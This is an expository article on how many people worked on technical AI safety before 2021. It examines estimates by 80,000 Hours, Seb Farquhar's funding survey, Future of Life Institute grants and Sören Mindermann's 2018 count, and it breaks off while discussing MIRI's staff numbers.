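# How many people worked on technical AI safety before 2021, and on which research agendas

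## What was being counted, and why people counted it

Technical AI safety is research on making advanced AI systems do what their designers intend. The term excludes policy, strategy and outreach, although some organisations did these alongside technical work. In the mid-2010s the field consisted of a few small institutes and some interested academics. It then spread to more university groups and to the AI companies. Between 2014 and 2020, career advisers, funders and members of the field tried several times to estimate the number of researchers.

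People counted AI safety researchers informally, and nobody ever took an official census of the field. The surviving records are scattered blog posts, advice pages and lists of names, whose compilers started from different sources and had different ideas of who belonged.

### Why the number mattered

People used the counts to argue about where one more person or dollar would do the most good. In this argument, a problem is "neglected" when few people work on it or little money goes to it, and that is a reason to favour it. An early version appears in *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), a research note from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social benefit. The note considers someone who values an outcome K times as highly as society does. In a simple model, society spreads its spending until the last dollar buys the same value everywhere, by society's standards.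 By that person's standards, the last dollar spent on the undervalued outcome then buys K times as much value as a dollar spent elsewhere. The note's example is animal suffering, with a K of 10. The reasoning did not require a headcount, and 80,000 Hours admitted that it did not know how much weight to give the result.

Headcounts enter with 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which measures neglect by the number of people or dollars already devoted to a problem. The framework splits the good that an extra person does into three factors, scale, solvability and neglectedness, which multiply as follows:

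good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra person)

The headcount is used to calculate the last factor. One more person adds 2% to a workforce of 50 but only 0.1% to a workforce of 1,000, so if the other two factors are equal, the recruit to the smaller field does twenty times as much good. This assumes diminishing returns, with the first people taking the best opportunities and leaving later ones less to do. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means that each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress.

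How exact the count needed to be depended on its use. On the framework's scale, a problem with 10 full-time staff scores 10 points for neglect, one with 100 scores 8 and one with 1,000 scores 6, so each tenfold increase in staff lowers the score by two points. An estimate of 50 AI safety researchers would therefore give a score 0.6 points higher than an estimate of 100. That difference hardly matters when comparing AI safety with a problem that tens of thousands of people work on, but the choice of estimate matters a good deal when calculating the value of one more safety researcher, because the higher count halves the answer.

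*Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (February 2017) describes the framework as the organisation's way of advising people on which problems are most pressing. Some readers acted on the numbers. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech (2020) recalled that figures like these, including an 80,000 Hours estimate of fewer than 100 people, had helped convince him that AI safety was the best thing to work on. He had since come to think they were too low.

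Funders reasoned in much the same way, but with fewer calculations. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a preliminary survey by a charity evaluator, cited the apparent lack of philanthropic attention as one reason for looking into the subject. GiveWell found that dedicated researchers gave the field very little attention, and that very little of this came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning. It listed the institutes working in the field and included budgets for two of them, but no staff numbers. It also questioned whether early work would be useful, which a headcount can't settle. If the largest risks were decades away, other people might do the most important work later, when the dangers were easier to understand, and early work could turn out redundant.

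A low headcount is weaker evidence that a problem deserves more people than it looks, and 80,000 Hours itself gives most of the reasons. Neglect is a good sign only if others stay away for bad reasons, and they may have looked at the problem and found it hopeless. In its framework, 80,000 Hours usually counts only "direct" effort, meaning work consciously aimed at the problem, and leaves out useful work done for other purposes. It corrects for this when scoring solvability, because doubling direct effort achieves less on a problem that benefits mostly from indirect effort. Anyone who quotes the headcount alone omits that correction. 80,000 Hours also warns that a motivated person could make a problem look more pressing by defining it differently. Several of the people who counted safety researchers also wanted to recruit more of them, which does not prove bias but is a reason to look closely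 at whom they left out.

There is also a case for counting people by research agenda. Linda Linsefors and Amber Dawn (2023), in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, argued that neglectedness is a property of solutions rather than problems, because almost nobody may be pursuing a promising approach to a crowded problem. On that view, a total for technical AI safety is of limited use to a newcomer, who needs to know how many people already work on the agenda she might join.

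### The groups on the lists

The same few groups recur from count to count.

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, does mathematical research on the foundations of safe AI. It raised about $1.24 million in 2014, according to GiveWell.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford that has since closed, studied threats to humanity's future in general, with a strong interest in AI.
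- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), based at UC Berkeley, formed around the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook.
- DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, had a safety team among its researchers.
- OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco that started in December 2015, had one as well.
- Google Brain, Google's own deep-learning research group, employed several people who published on safety.
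- Academic grantees were university researchers with money for particular safety projects, much of it at first from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit to which Elon Musk gave $10 million in 2015.
- Independents worked without an institutional post, on small grants or their own savings.

### Agent foundations and machine learning

Researchers in these groups disagreed about what to study, so they produced two kinds of work that an outsider could easily mistake for different disciplines.

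Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on how an idealised reasoning agent should decide, learn and represent itself. Its founding document is *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by Soares and Fallenstein, who were both then at MIRI. MIRI announced it on 23 December 2014, along with six supporting papers, in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The original title was *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI changed it in 2016 to distinguish the agenda from a second one, on machine learning, to which MIRI then planned to give about half its time.

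Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory to come before engineering, as it had in computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible moves. No computer could carry out that search, but the description made clear what a practical chess program should approximate. They thought that general intelligence lacked any such description, and that it would be reckless to build a smarter-than-human system without one. They also chose topics partly for being "uncrowded". They considered program verification, which means proving that software meets its specification, crucial to reliable systems, but left it out mainly because an active community already worked on it. Neglectedness therefore affected what the agenda contained, as well as how outsiders judged the field.

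One of their problems concerns the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores one point more whatever the opponent does, so the standard advice is to defect. But if the player is a computer program and the opponent is an exact copy of it, the two are certain to make the same choice, even though neither can influence the other. The only possible outcomes are then 2 points each and 1 point each. Ordinary causal reasoning holds the opponent's move fixed while varying the player's own, so it still recommends defection, which gives each program 1 point instead of 2. A better theory would have to specify what would follow if a program output something it does not in fact output. It would also have to define what counts as a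 copy, including whether a program qualifies if it implements the same algorithm in another language, or if it makes the same choice 98% of the time. Research on such questions consists largely of definitions and proofs and needs no trained system.

Machine-learning-based safety, or ML-based safety, studies machine learning systems, either as they exist or scaled up. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), by six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and UC Berkeley, did the most to define it. The paper covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. The researchers list five problems they considered ready for experiments: avoiding side effects, stopping a system from gaming its reward, supervising it when human feedback is expensive, letting it explore safely, and keeping it reliable in conditions unlike those of its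 training.

Side effects are a good example. Suppose a robot is rewarded for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. Since the reward mentions only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. Its designers can add a penalty for broken vases, but they would also have to anticipate everything else in the room that the robot could damage. They might instead penalise any change from the room's initial state, but the robot will then resist changes that have nothing to do with it, including those that other people make. A more careful proposal penalises only the difference between the room's state and the state it would have been in if the robot had stood still. Even that can fail, because standing still is not a safe baseline for a robot that is already carrying something heavy. Amodei and colleagues also suggest that a robot might learn a general penalty from training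 on many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. A researcher can program each of these proposals, train an agent with it and observe how it fails.

Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the paper, called part of this work "prosaic alignment" in an essay of November 2016. He used "prosaic" for advanced AI that could match human behaviour without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, for instance through known training methods and far more computing power. He put the chance that people would build such a system at more than 10%, and argued that researchers could start on its safety at once because the basic techniques were already available. Some researchers, especially at MIRI, disagreed because they thought that making such a system safe was probably infeasible and that safety would require a much deeper understanding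 of intelligence. Prosaic alignment is narrower than ML-based safety, which also includes work such as training a speech recogniser to flag words it may have transcribed wrongly, whatever the researcher expects of future AI.

The two camps often shared topics. A chart in MIRI's July announcement, *New paper* (2016), matches problems across the different agendas, and several have a rough counterpart on the other side. For example, both founding documents discuss how to build an agent that does not resist being switched off. The camps differ more clearly in where they start. According to MIRI, agent foundations starts with the least understood long-term problems, while *Concrete Problems* starts with those most applicable to present systems. Sorting researchers by topic alone will therefore misplace some of them. Sorting by the object and method of their work is more reliable.

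### Lists, hours and agendas

Any count of the field depends first on whom it includes. A compiler can start from staff pages, grant records, authors of papers or members of a forum, and each source includes people the others miss. The Future of Life Institute's first call for proposals drew about 300 applications, for nearly $100 million in all. A compiler could count all of those applicants as safety researchers, only those who won a grant, or only those who would have done the work anyway. Lists also overlap. *Concrete Problems* lists Christiano under UC Berkeley, while its acknowledgements credit a Future of Life Institute grant and mention contract work at OpenAI. A compiler who added up university researchers, grantees and company staff could have counted him three times.

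Part-time work also complicates the count. A headcount includes each person as one, however little they work, while a full-time equivalent (FTE) is a unit of working time, so two people at half time make one FTE. A group with three full-time staff and four people who each give a quarter of their week has a headcount of seven but an FTE figure of 3 + 4 × ¼ = 4. 80,000 Hours' scoring table is based on full-time staff, so using the headcount would overstate this group's effort by 75%. The gap was probably widest among unpaid contributors, since Leech said the field had "a lot of hobbyists". The same problem arises with company researchers who divided their time between safety and making systems more capable.

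Most compilers gave only a total and did not sort people by agenda. Those who did sort them had to decide how to count someone who spent half her week on decision theory and half on reinforcement learning. Listing her under one agenda hides half her work, and listing her under both counts her twice in the total. Counting her as half a person under each avoids both problems.

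## Seb Farquhar's overview of the field from 2014 to 2016

GiveWell's August 2015 overview listed five organisations in the field but gave no staff numbers. It gave financial figures of about $1 million a year each for MIRI and FHI. The Future of Life Institute, the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence were too new to have financial figures. A footnote names dozens of people who had signed an open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI, but signing it doesn't show that they did such research.

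A reader can't work out a headcount from the two budgets either. FHI's figure of about £700,000 for 2013 covered all its work, not only AI, and MIRI's figure is the donations it received in 2014 rather than its spending.

### Spending from 2014 to 2017

In February 2017, the blog of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford charity, published a fuller survey, Seb Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. Farquhar measured the field by its funding, which he considered more objective and easier to assess than other measures, though he allowed that some of those, including the distribution of people, might matter more. The Future of Life Institute, whose grants make up a good part of the funding he counted, paid for the project behind the survey.

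Farquhar included the budgets of organisations "explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence". An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. An organisation qualified if it described its work this way or if people in the field pointed it out to him. If only part of an organisation worked on AI safety, he estimated that share from its list of projects. He left out near-term AI policy. He also left out computer scientists who worked on verification, control, auditing or transparency for other reasons, because he found it hard to judge how relevant their work was or to find out what it cost.

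The table below gives his estimates in millions of dollars. The strategy row covers research on how the arrival of advanced AI might go and what institutions should do about it.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, academic | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical, industry | 0.00 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical, non-profit | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
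| All technical | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics, outreach, rationality training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.75 | 3.28 | 6.56 | 9.09 |

Farquhar gives a higher forecast for 2017, $10.5 million, elsewhere in the post, but his totals up to 2016 are the same in both places. By those totals, spending almost doubled in 2015 and doubled again in 2016. Technical spending grew faster, rising from 54% of the total in 2014 to 71% in 2016.

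The 2014 column contains only MIRI and FHI. Farquhar put all of FHI's $0.80 million under strategy, although he says FHI also did a limited amount of technical work. The technical figure for that year is therefore MIRI's spending alone, which is about $290,000 less than the revenue GiveWell had reported.

According to Farquhar, more than 50 organisations had programmes explicitly related to AI safety by 2016. His budget entries cover 45 programmes under 33 names, with Stanford appearing four times and MIRI and Carnegie Mellon three times each, so the figure of 50 looks more like a rough count of programmes than of organisations. It is also a poor basis for estimating staff numbers, since many of these programmes consisted of a single small grant.

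### Staff at the end of 2016

Farquhar gives staff figures for four technical groups, all as of the end of 2016. MIRI was the largest, with 7 research fellows. Google DeepMind was probably second, with 3 to 4 FTE, most of whom had only just joined. For the other two, he wrote that "OpenAI and GoogleBrain probably have 0.5-1.5 FTEs". He pieced these numbers together from anecdotes about hiring, and DeepMind had not confirmed its figure.

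The sentence about OpenAI and Google Brain does not make clear whether the range applies to each company or to both together. If it applies to each, the three industry teams add up as follows:

- low end: 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4 FTE
- high end: 4 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 7 FTE

If it applies to both together, the sums are smaller:

- low end: 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 FTE
- high end: 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 FTE

His staffing figures can be checked against his spending figures. He assumed that a safety researcher cost a company about $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing, so industry spending of $1.6 million in 2016 corresponds to 5.3 researchers, which is compatible with either reading. But his separate entries of $150,000 for Google Brain and $450,000 for OpenAI correspond to 0.5 and 1.5 researchers, and these were most likely his staffing figures for the two companies. They would then have had 2 FTE between them,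 and the three industry teams would have had 5 to 6.

Adding MIRI's seven fellows gives a total of 12 or 13 people on this reading, or between 10.5 and 14 if the other readings are included. These totals assume that all seven fellows worked full time, because Farquhar counted people at MIRI but hours worked at the companies.

Even a generous version of this total covers only part of the field. Farquhar gives no number of technical researchers for FHI or for CHAI, which was only getting started. He listed $50,000 for CHAI in 2016 and forecast $500,000 for 2017, and he warned that slow hiring at new centres would hold spending down. Because he collected the budgets of organisations, he could not count anyone who worked on safety without an employer or a grant. The largest omission is the university researchers with Future of Life Institute grants. His spending table includes their grants, but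 he never estimated how many people the money supported.

### Why spending is a poor guide to headcount

Dividing the technical budget by a typical salary can't reliably fill these gaps, because the cost per researcher differed too much between employers. At $300,000 each, the $4.66 million for 2016 would pay for 15 to 16 researchers. But MIRI's budget of $1.75 million came to $250,000 for each research fellow, because it also covered the rest of the organisation, and many of the university grants were around $60,000 a year. A million dollars could therefore pay for four fellows at MIRI, three researchers at a company or sixteen university projects.

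Farquhar acknowledged that if a researcher left a lightly funded post at a non-profit for OpenAI, their cost in his model would rise roughly tenfold. Suppose ten people work on safety at a non-profit for $30,000 a year each, and one of them takes a company job at $300,000. Recorded spending rises from $300,000 to $570,000, but the field still has ten people. Several key researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI in this period, so Farquhar thought the rise in company spending might overstate the growth of the field. He also noted that the same researcher could conceivably be ten times as valuable at DeepMind as elsewhere. If so, spending might be a better measure of useful effort than headcount, but it would still be a bad measure of how many people worked on safety.

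Some of the industry figures are also hard to reconcile with the dates. Farquhar tried to record money in the year the work took place, and he entered $1 million for DeepMind in 2016, enough for 3.3 researchers for the full year. Yet he says that most of the new hires arrived right at the end of the year. If one researcher had been there all year and three more joined in December, the cost would have been less than $400,000. Similarly, he entered $150,000 for OpenAI in 2015, enough for half a researcher for twelve months, although the company had existed only since December. He called his industry estimates "very rough" and based them on conversations with some of the researchers and with people outside the companies. The errors are small in absolute terms, but the field was also small, and an extra $600,000 for DeepMind is about 9% of all the spending he found in 2016.

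### The Future of Life Institute grantees

Most of the names in Farquhar's entries come from one competition. After Elon Musk pledged his $10 million in January 2015, the Future of Life Institute planned to award about $6 million of it in a first round. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains why the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that then shared staff with GiveWell, added $1,186,000. The grantmaker thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Musk's donation also came with the condition that the institute pay out $2 million a year for three years, so projects lasting one or two years would have left part of the money unspent.

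The institute announced in July 2015 that 37 teams would share about $7 million in grants (*$11M AI safety research program launched*). Its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the total as $6.5 million and describes the recipients as "37 researchers". The 37 include the leaders of projects that were not technical, such as studies of legal liability, the economics of AI and autonomous weapons, and a $1.5 million centre for AI strategy under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The count also leaves out any team members other than the person whose name heads each grant. Farquhar classed 21 of the projects as technical AI safety, one at MIRI and the other 20 in academia.

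The grants for those 20 academic projects probably paid for little working time, though the amount is harder to estimate. In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, Open Philanthropy was surprised by how cheap many of the projects were. Many ran for three years on an average of around $60,000 a year, less than it would have expected a single graduate student to cost. The institute had encouraged small budgets by lowering the average grant to fund more projects and by telling finalists that bids under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. GiveWell thought that the pressure on budgets might have led some strong applicants from leading institutions to withdraw, which could partly explain why deep learning, then the fastest-advancing branch of machine learning, was somewhat under-represented.

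The grants therefore increased the headcount much more than the amount of full-time work. Adding one lead investigator per academic project to the 12 or 13 people at MIRI and the companies would bring the total to the low thirties. Many of these investigators would be professors spending a fraction of their week on the project, and the grant might not have paid for even one full-time assistant. The total could also count people twice if, like Paul Christiano, they had a grant and worked at OpenAI.

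It is also unclear how many of them were new to the field, or worked in it at all. Open Philanthropy judged that eight of the grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) who would have been somewhat likely to pursue similar projects anyway. It had also become more worried about researchers who proposed safety work in name only and carried on with what they would have done regardless. But it credited the competition with prompting researchers in neighbouring fields to consider safety work, though it did not know how large this effect had been. The institute reported 43 peer-reviewed papers from the grants by the spring of 2017.

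Farquhar's inclusion rule also fits the grants poorly. Stefano Ermon of Stanford, for instance, proposed developing probabilistic reasoning methods with guarantees on the quality of their results, for autonomous agents such as self-driving cars. He discussed neither superintelligence nor existential risk in his project summary or abstract. Farquhar counted the project as technical AI safety, as he did one on faster verification of cyber-physical systems, which combine software with machinery. His rule would have excluded the same people doing the same research on a government grant. In practice, whether he counted an academic depended almost entirely on whether they had won money from the Future of Life Institute.

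Finally, to estimate when the grantees did their work, Farquhar assumed that each spent nothing in 2015, 37% of the grant in 2016, 31% in 2017 and 32% later. He also allowed for a delay of several months while the money passed through university offices. He derived the percentages from aggregate data and warned that they would not fit individual grants.

Farquhar's schedule fits at least one grant poorly. In *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015), Katja Grace announced $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute for her project, which studies when AI might reach human level and so belongs under strategy. Together with $8,700 from FHI, the grant would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Grace planned to spend the Future of Life Institute's money over the twelve months from September 2015, but Farquhar's schedule assigns about $18,000 of it to 2016, $15,000 to 2017 and $16,000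 to later years.

The schedule makes the field look less active in 2015 than it probably was. The institute had expected most projects to begin by September 2015. A three-year project that began then and spent evenly would have spent 11% of its money that year, since 4 of its 36 months fell in 2015. For the academic technical projects, that is roughly $350,000, where Farquhar's table has zero. Some of the jump in 2016 therefore comes from his assumption about delays, and academic researchers may have been working in years when the table shows no academic spending.

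Farquhar expected the academic grants to run out in 2018 and saw a risk that funding would drop suddenly, though the Future of Life Institute had just announced a second round. That round was much smaller. According to the institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams requested a total of $47 million and the institute awarded $2 million, this time for work on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's).

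### The $9.09 million total

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech quoted a "grand total" of $9.09 million, which he attributed to Farquhar and dated 2018. The date is misleading, because the figure is Farquhar's forecast for 2017. It appears in the copy of his overview that CEA cross-posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, last updated on 7 February 2017. Farquhar called his 2017 data "a very loose guess" and said that little could yet be said about 2018.

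The text of that copy also gives $10.5 million for 2017, as do the original on CEA's blog and the version that AI Impacts reposted on 20 February 2017. Most of the difference comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. Farquhar had no budget figure for it, so he wrote "tbd" in the table but assumed $1 million in his charts. Adding that to the table's stated total of $9.09 million gives $10.09 million, which leaves about $0.4 million unexplained. The lines of the table add up to $9.06 million, slightly less than the stated total.

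Leech repeated Farquhar's caveat that the total leaves out people working on verification, transparency and similar topics for reasons other than AI safety, but he did not mention that it includes strategy, ethics and outreach. The technical part of the forecast is $5.66 million. At Farquhar's rate of $300,000 per industry researcher, the total would pay for 30 people and the technical part for 19.

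## Round totals from career advisers and journalists, 2017 to 2021

Farquhar never gave a headcount for the whole field, but Robert Wiblin (2017) did in the same year. In *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing a career, he estimated that "fewer than 100 people in the world" were working on how to make AI safe. Over the next few years, other round totals appeared in Vox, a presentation and a Twitter thread. These totals cover different people, and some may go back to the same source, so they can't be treated as a series of measurements.

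### "Fewer than 100" in 2017

80,000 Hours announced an earlier version of the guide in April 2016, in *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer*. It called the work "mostly neglected" and put total funding at well under $10 million a year. Wiblin later kept the argument about funding and added the headcount, which he contrasted with the billions that others were spending to make AI more powerful.

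It isn't clear whom he counted. In his introduction he wrote about people working on how to make AI safe, and in his summary he wrote that fewer than 100 were "directly working on the problem", which he had just described as controlling highly intelligent machines. Both phrases suggest technical research, but a few lines later he listed research into how governments should handle AI among the best ways to work on the same problem. The total may therefore include strategy researchers, and perhaps support staff, who by his estimate made up around half the people even at a research organisation. If so, there were far fewer than 100 technical researchers.

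His wording also sets no minimum number of hours, so a professor who spent one day a week on a Future of Life Institute grant could have been one of the hundred.

Wiblin's headcount may come from Farquhar's overview, and his spending figures almost certainly do. He attached the same footnote to the headcount and to his statement that the world would spend only $9 million on the problem in 2017, and he added that spending in 2015 had been just $3 million. These amounts match Farquhar's totals of $9.09 million and $3.28 million. 80,000 Hours was then part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had published the overview.

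Farquhar gave staff figures for only four groups, so Wiblin would have had to work out a total himself. He could have used 80,000 Hours' own scoring scale, on which a problem with 100 full-time staff and one with $10 million a year both get 8 points for neglect, making one person equivalent to $100,000 a year. At that rate, $9 million pays for 90 people, which he could have rounded to "fewer than 100".

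We can only guess whether he did this. He had also interviewed people who could have told him the size of their teams, including Nate Soares of MIRI, Jan Leike of DeepMind and Miles Brundage of FHI, and 80,000 Hours kept a list of every organisation it knew to be working on AI safety. But if he did calculate his headcount from Farquhar's budget, it adds no information to that budget. The result would also depend heavily on the rate he used, since Farquhar's rate for industry researchers gives only 30 people.

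### Vox and a presentation

Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) lists two more past estimates before giving its own count. He cites a Vox article for the estimate that about 50 people in the world worked full time on technical AI safety in 2020, and a presentation for the estimate that fewer than 100 worked full time on technical AI alignment in 2021. He doesn't give the method or original source for either number.

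The year of the Vox figure is doubtful. The article is probably Kelsey Piper's introduction to the subject for general readers, *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, whose web address contains the date 21 December 2018. The EA Handbook, a collection of introductory readings on effective altruism, linked to it in November 2020, which could explain why McAleese placed the figure in 2020. Vox may also have revised the article by then. If the number was already there in 2018, plotting it at 2020 makes growth before 2020 look slower than it was, and growth towards the larger totals of 2021 and 2022 look faster.

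Both of these totals count only people who worked full time on technical safety, so they could be much lower than Wiblin's broader total without contradicting it. For example, if 50 people worked full time on technical safety, 20 professors spent a day a week on it and 25 people worked on strategy, Vox's figure would be exactly right. Wiblin's description would also hold, because the field would have 95 people in it.

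In the same list, McAleese reports that effective altruism had about 2,000 "highly engaged" members in 2021 and that 450 of them were working on AI safety. The figure of 450 is more than four times the presentation's upper limit for that year. It excludes everyone outside the movement, so a complete count using the same definition would be higher. The most likely explanation is that "working on AI safety" includes policy, strategy, support work and part-time effort, while the presentation covered only full-time technical research.

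### Benjamin Todd's recollection

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a lower figure for 2017 in a 2022 Twitter thread arguing that AI safety had not become saturated with people. According to McAleese's summary, Todd estimated that the field had grown from about 30 researchers in 2017 to about 100, spread across about 10 groups of about 10 each. He compared this with more than 100,000 people working to make AI more capable.

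Todd's figure of 30 is compatible with the figure 80,000 Hours had published at the time, because Wiblin gave an upper bound of fewer than 100. They were probably also counting different people. Todd counted researchers in groups, most likely technical ones, while Wiblin may have included everyone who worked on the problem. If 30 technical researchers had an equal number of support staff, in line with Wiblin's estimate of one half, the total would be 60, leaving room for up to 39 strategy researchers, part-time academics and independents within Wiblin's bound.

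Todd's figure is also close to the total in the low thirties that Farquhar's overview implies if each academic grant counts as one person. This may be a coincidence, because someone thinking of groups with several researchers each would probably have left out most of the grantees.

In a comment under McAleese's post on 3 October 2022, Todd described the thread as "off the top of head" and said that it missed the last year of growth, so its figure of 100 describes roughly 2021. That figure is also the product of two round guesses, and small errors in both would change it a lot, since 8 groups of 8 make 64 people and 12 groups of 12 make 144. In the same comment, Todd gave his latest estimate as 300 technical researchers, which he thought more likely to be too high than too low. A field of 100 is unlikely to have tripled in about a year, so much of the difference probably comes from a wider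 or more careful count. His figure for 2017 may have been too low for the same reason, but even twice that number would have been below Wiblin's limit.

If the number of researchers grew at a steady rate from 30 in 2017 to 100 in 2021, it rose about 35% a year, reaching 41 in 2018, 55 in 2019 and 74 in 2020. Vox's figure of 50 fits the earlier years better than 2020, but these figures are too rough to date one from another.

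### Whether the totals confirm one another

| Source | Year described | Total | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin | 2017 | fewer than 100 | people working on how to make AI safe, possibly including strategy and support staff |
| Todd's thread | 2017 | about 30 | researchers in safety groups |
| Vox | 2020, or possibly 2018 | about 50 | full-time, technical |
| Presentation | 2021 | fewer than 100 | full-time, technical |
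| Todd's thread | about 2021 | about 100 | researchers in about 10 safety groups |
| Effective altruism figure | 2021 | 450 | highly engaged members working on AI safety |

Apart from the 450, every total in the table is an upper bound or a round guess. None has a known list of names, so nobody can check who was counted or remove duplicates. None divides the field by research agenda either, so a reader cannot tell whether most of the 30 or the 50 worked on agent foundations or on machine learning. 80,000 Hours' later estimates, such as Benjamin Hilton's *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), do separate technical research from other work and give a range.

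Several estimates near 100 are good evidence for that number only if people arrived at them separately, and Wiblin and Farquhar probably did not. Gavin Leech quoted both at the start of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, one for people and the other for money, along with two other signs of how small the field was. An 80,000 Hours figure from 2019 put spending at less than $50 million a year, which covers both AI safety and work on catastrophic biological risks. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, FHI's director, remarked that any one of the company buildings along a highway has more resources than humanity spends on AI safety. These four quotations do not represent four separate investigations, because two come from 80,000 Hours and Farquhar's is probably the source of Wiblin's.

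Todd's recollection does not independently confirm 80,000 Hours' 2017 figure either, since he helped to run the organisation when it published that figure. The presentation could have taken its number from 80,000 Hours or from what people in the field believed. By 2022, McAleese could describe 100 full-time researchers as "a generally accepted order-of-magnitude estimate", so a speaker would not have had to count anyone to put a number on a slide. Vox's 50 is more likely to have a separate origin because it differs from the others, but a journalist's most likely source was somebody in the field, who may have known the same groups and estimates.

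A slightly later post, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, borrows its total in the same way. It takes a figure of 300 full-time technical researchers from "a recent post", calls it plausible "if we're counting generously", and compares it with at least 100,000 researchers in machine learning to get a ratio of about 300 to 1. Anyone who cites both posts for the figure of 300 is therefore citing only one count. The ratio also depends on which total the writer happened to find, and would have been 1,000 to 1 with Todd's 100.

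### Why the advisers could manage with a rough number

A better count would have made little difference to 80,000 Hours' main purpose, which was advising readers on which problem to work on. Wiblin was comparing AI safety with far larger efforts. By his figures, the world spent over 100 times as much on speeding up the development of machine intelligence, and 26,000 times as much on biomedical research. A field of 50 people and a field of 100 are both tiny by comparison. He also scored neglect by annual funding rather than headcount, giving AI safety 8 points out of 12 based on $10 million a year. Using Todd's 30 people instead would have raised the score to about 9, but the problem was already in the organisation's first tier of recommendations.

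Leech thought that such figures were too low, but he too concluded that a larger field would "probably not" change the cause's priority, because the effort was still extremely small relative to investment in AI capabilities. In the comments on his post, Todd pointed out that for most problems, counts of direct effort leave out indirect work. An undercount therefore makes AI safety rank too high only if it misses more work there than elsewhere. Todd acknowledged that this was more likely for fields that looked very small, so AI safety might be less neglected relative to climate change than it had seemed. Leech replied that the absolute level matters too, since people in the field need to know whether thousands of others are about to join them.

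The defence does not cover estimates of the value of one more safety researcher, which depend on how many people are already at work. Wiblin estimated that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%. If every doubling has the same effect, one more person of average ability reduces the risk by about 0.014% when 100 people are already at work, which was Wiblin's limit, and by about 0.047% when only 30 are, which was the number Todd remembered.

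An upper bound also cannot show how fast the field was growing. "Fewer than 100" could have been true in both 2017 and 2021 whether the field stayed the same size or tripled.

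## Sören Mindermann's count of September 2018

Sören Mindermann's count came from a list of individual researchers, whereas career advisers and journalists gave round totals. It came up in March 2019, when Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, asked about the size of the field on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers are interested in AI safety. Arnold wanted to compare the progress researchers had made in 2018 towards general AI with their progress towards making it safe. He assumed that nobody could measure this, so he asked how much money and how many researchers had gone into each. He would have preferred to know the hours of research, but would accept a headcount.

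Mindermann answered that in September 2018 he had counted "37 researchers with safety focus plus MIRI researchers". He described them as mostly focused on artificial general intelligence and at least at PhD level. He had also counted another 38 people who worked on safety part-time, to varying degrees. His profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Sören Mindermann*, lists an Oxford doctorate in machine learning and, later, the post of scientific lead for the first International AI Safety Report.

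He offered to email his spreadsheet to anyone who wanted it and said it was also in an 80,000 Hours Google group on AI safety. No public copy seems to exist, so readers without access can't check the names or see how he treated borderline cases. His one-line description doesn't settle some of these cases. "PhD level" could mean only people with a finished doctorate, or also doctoral students, who did much of the research at university centres such as CHAI, and "mostly" allows for exceptions.

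He also didn't explain why he kept MIRI separate. Perhaps he did so because some of its staff didn't meet his PhD criterion, since MIRI (2018) told prospective recruits in its fundraising post that November that they needed neither a PhD nor research experience. MIRI's researchers probably come on top of the 37, so the total depends on how many there were. His wording could also mean that the 37 already included them, but then he would have had little reason to mention MIRI.

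### MIRI's research staff in 2018

MIRI's updates from 2018 list new hires but give no total. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) reported that it had gained eight research staff since the end of 2017, and that a ninth, due in February 2020, would bring the team to 20. If these were net gains, it had 20 − 9 = 11 research staff at the end of 2017.

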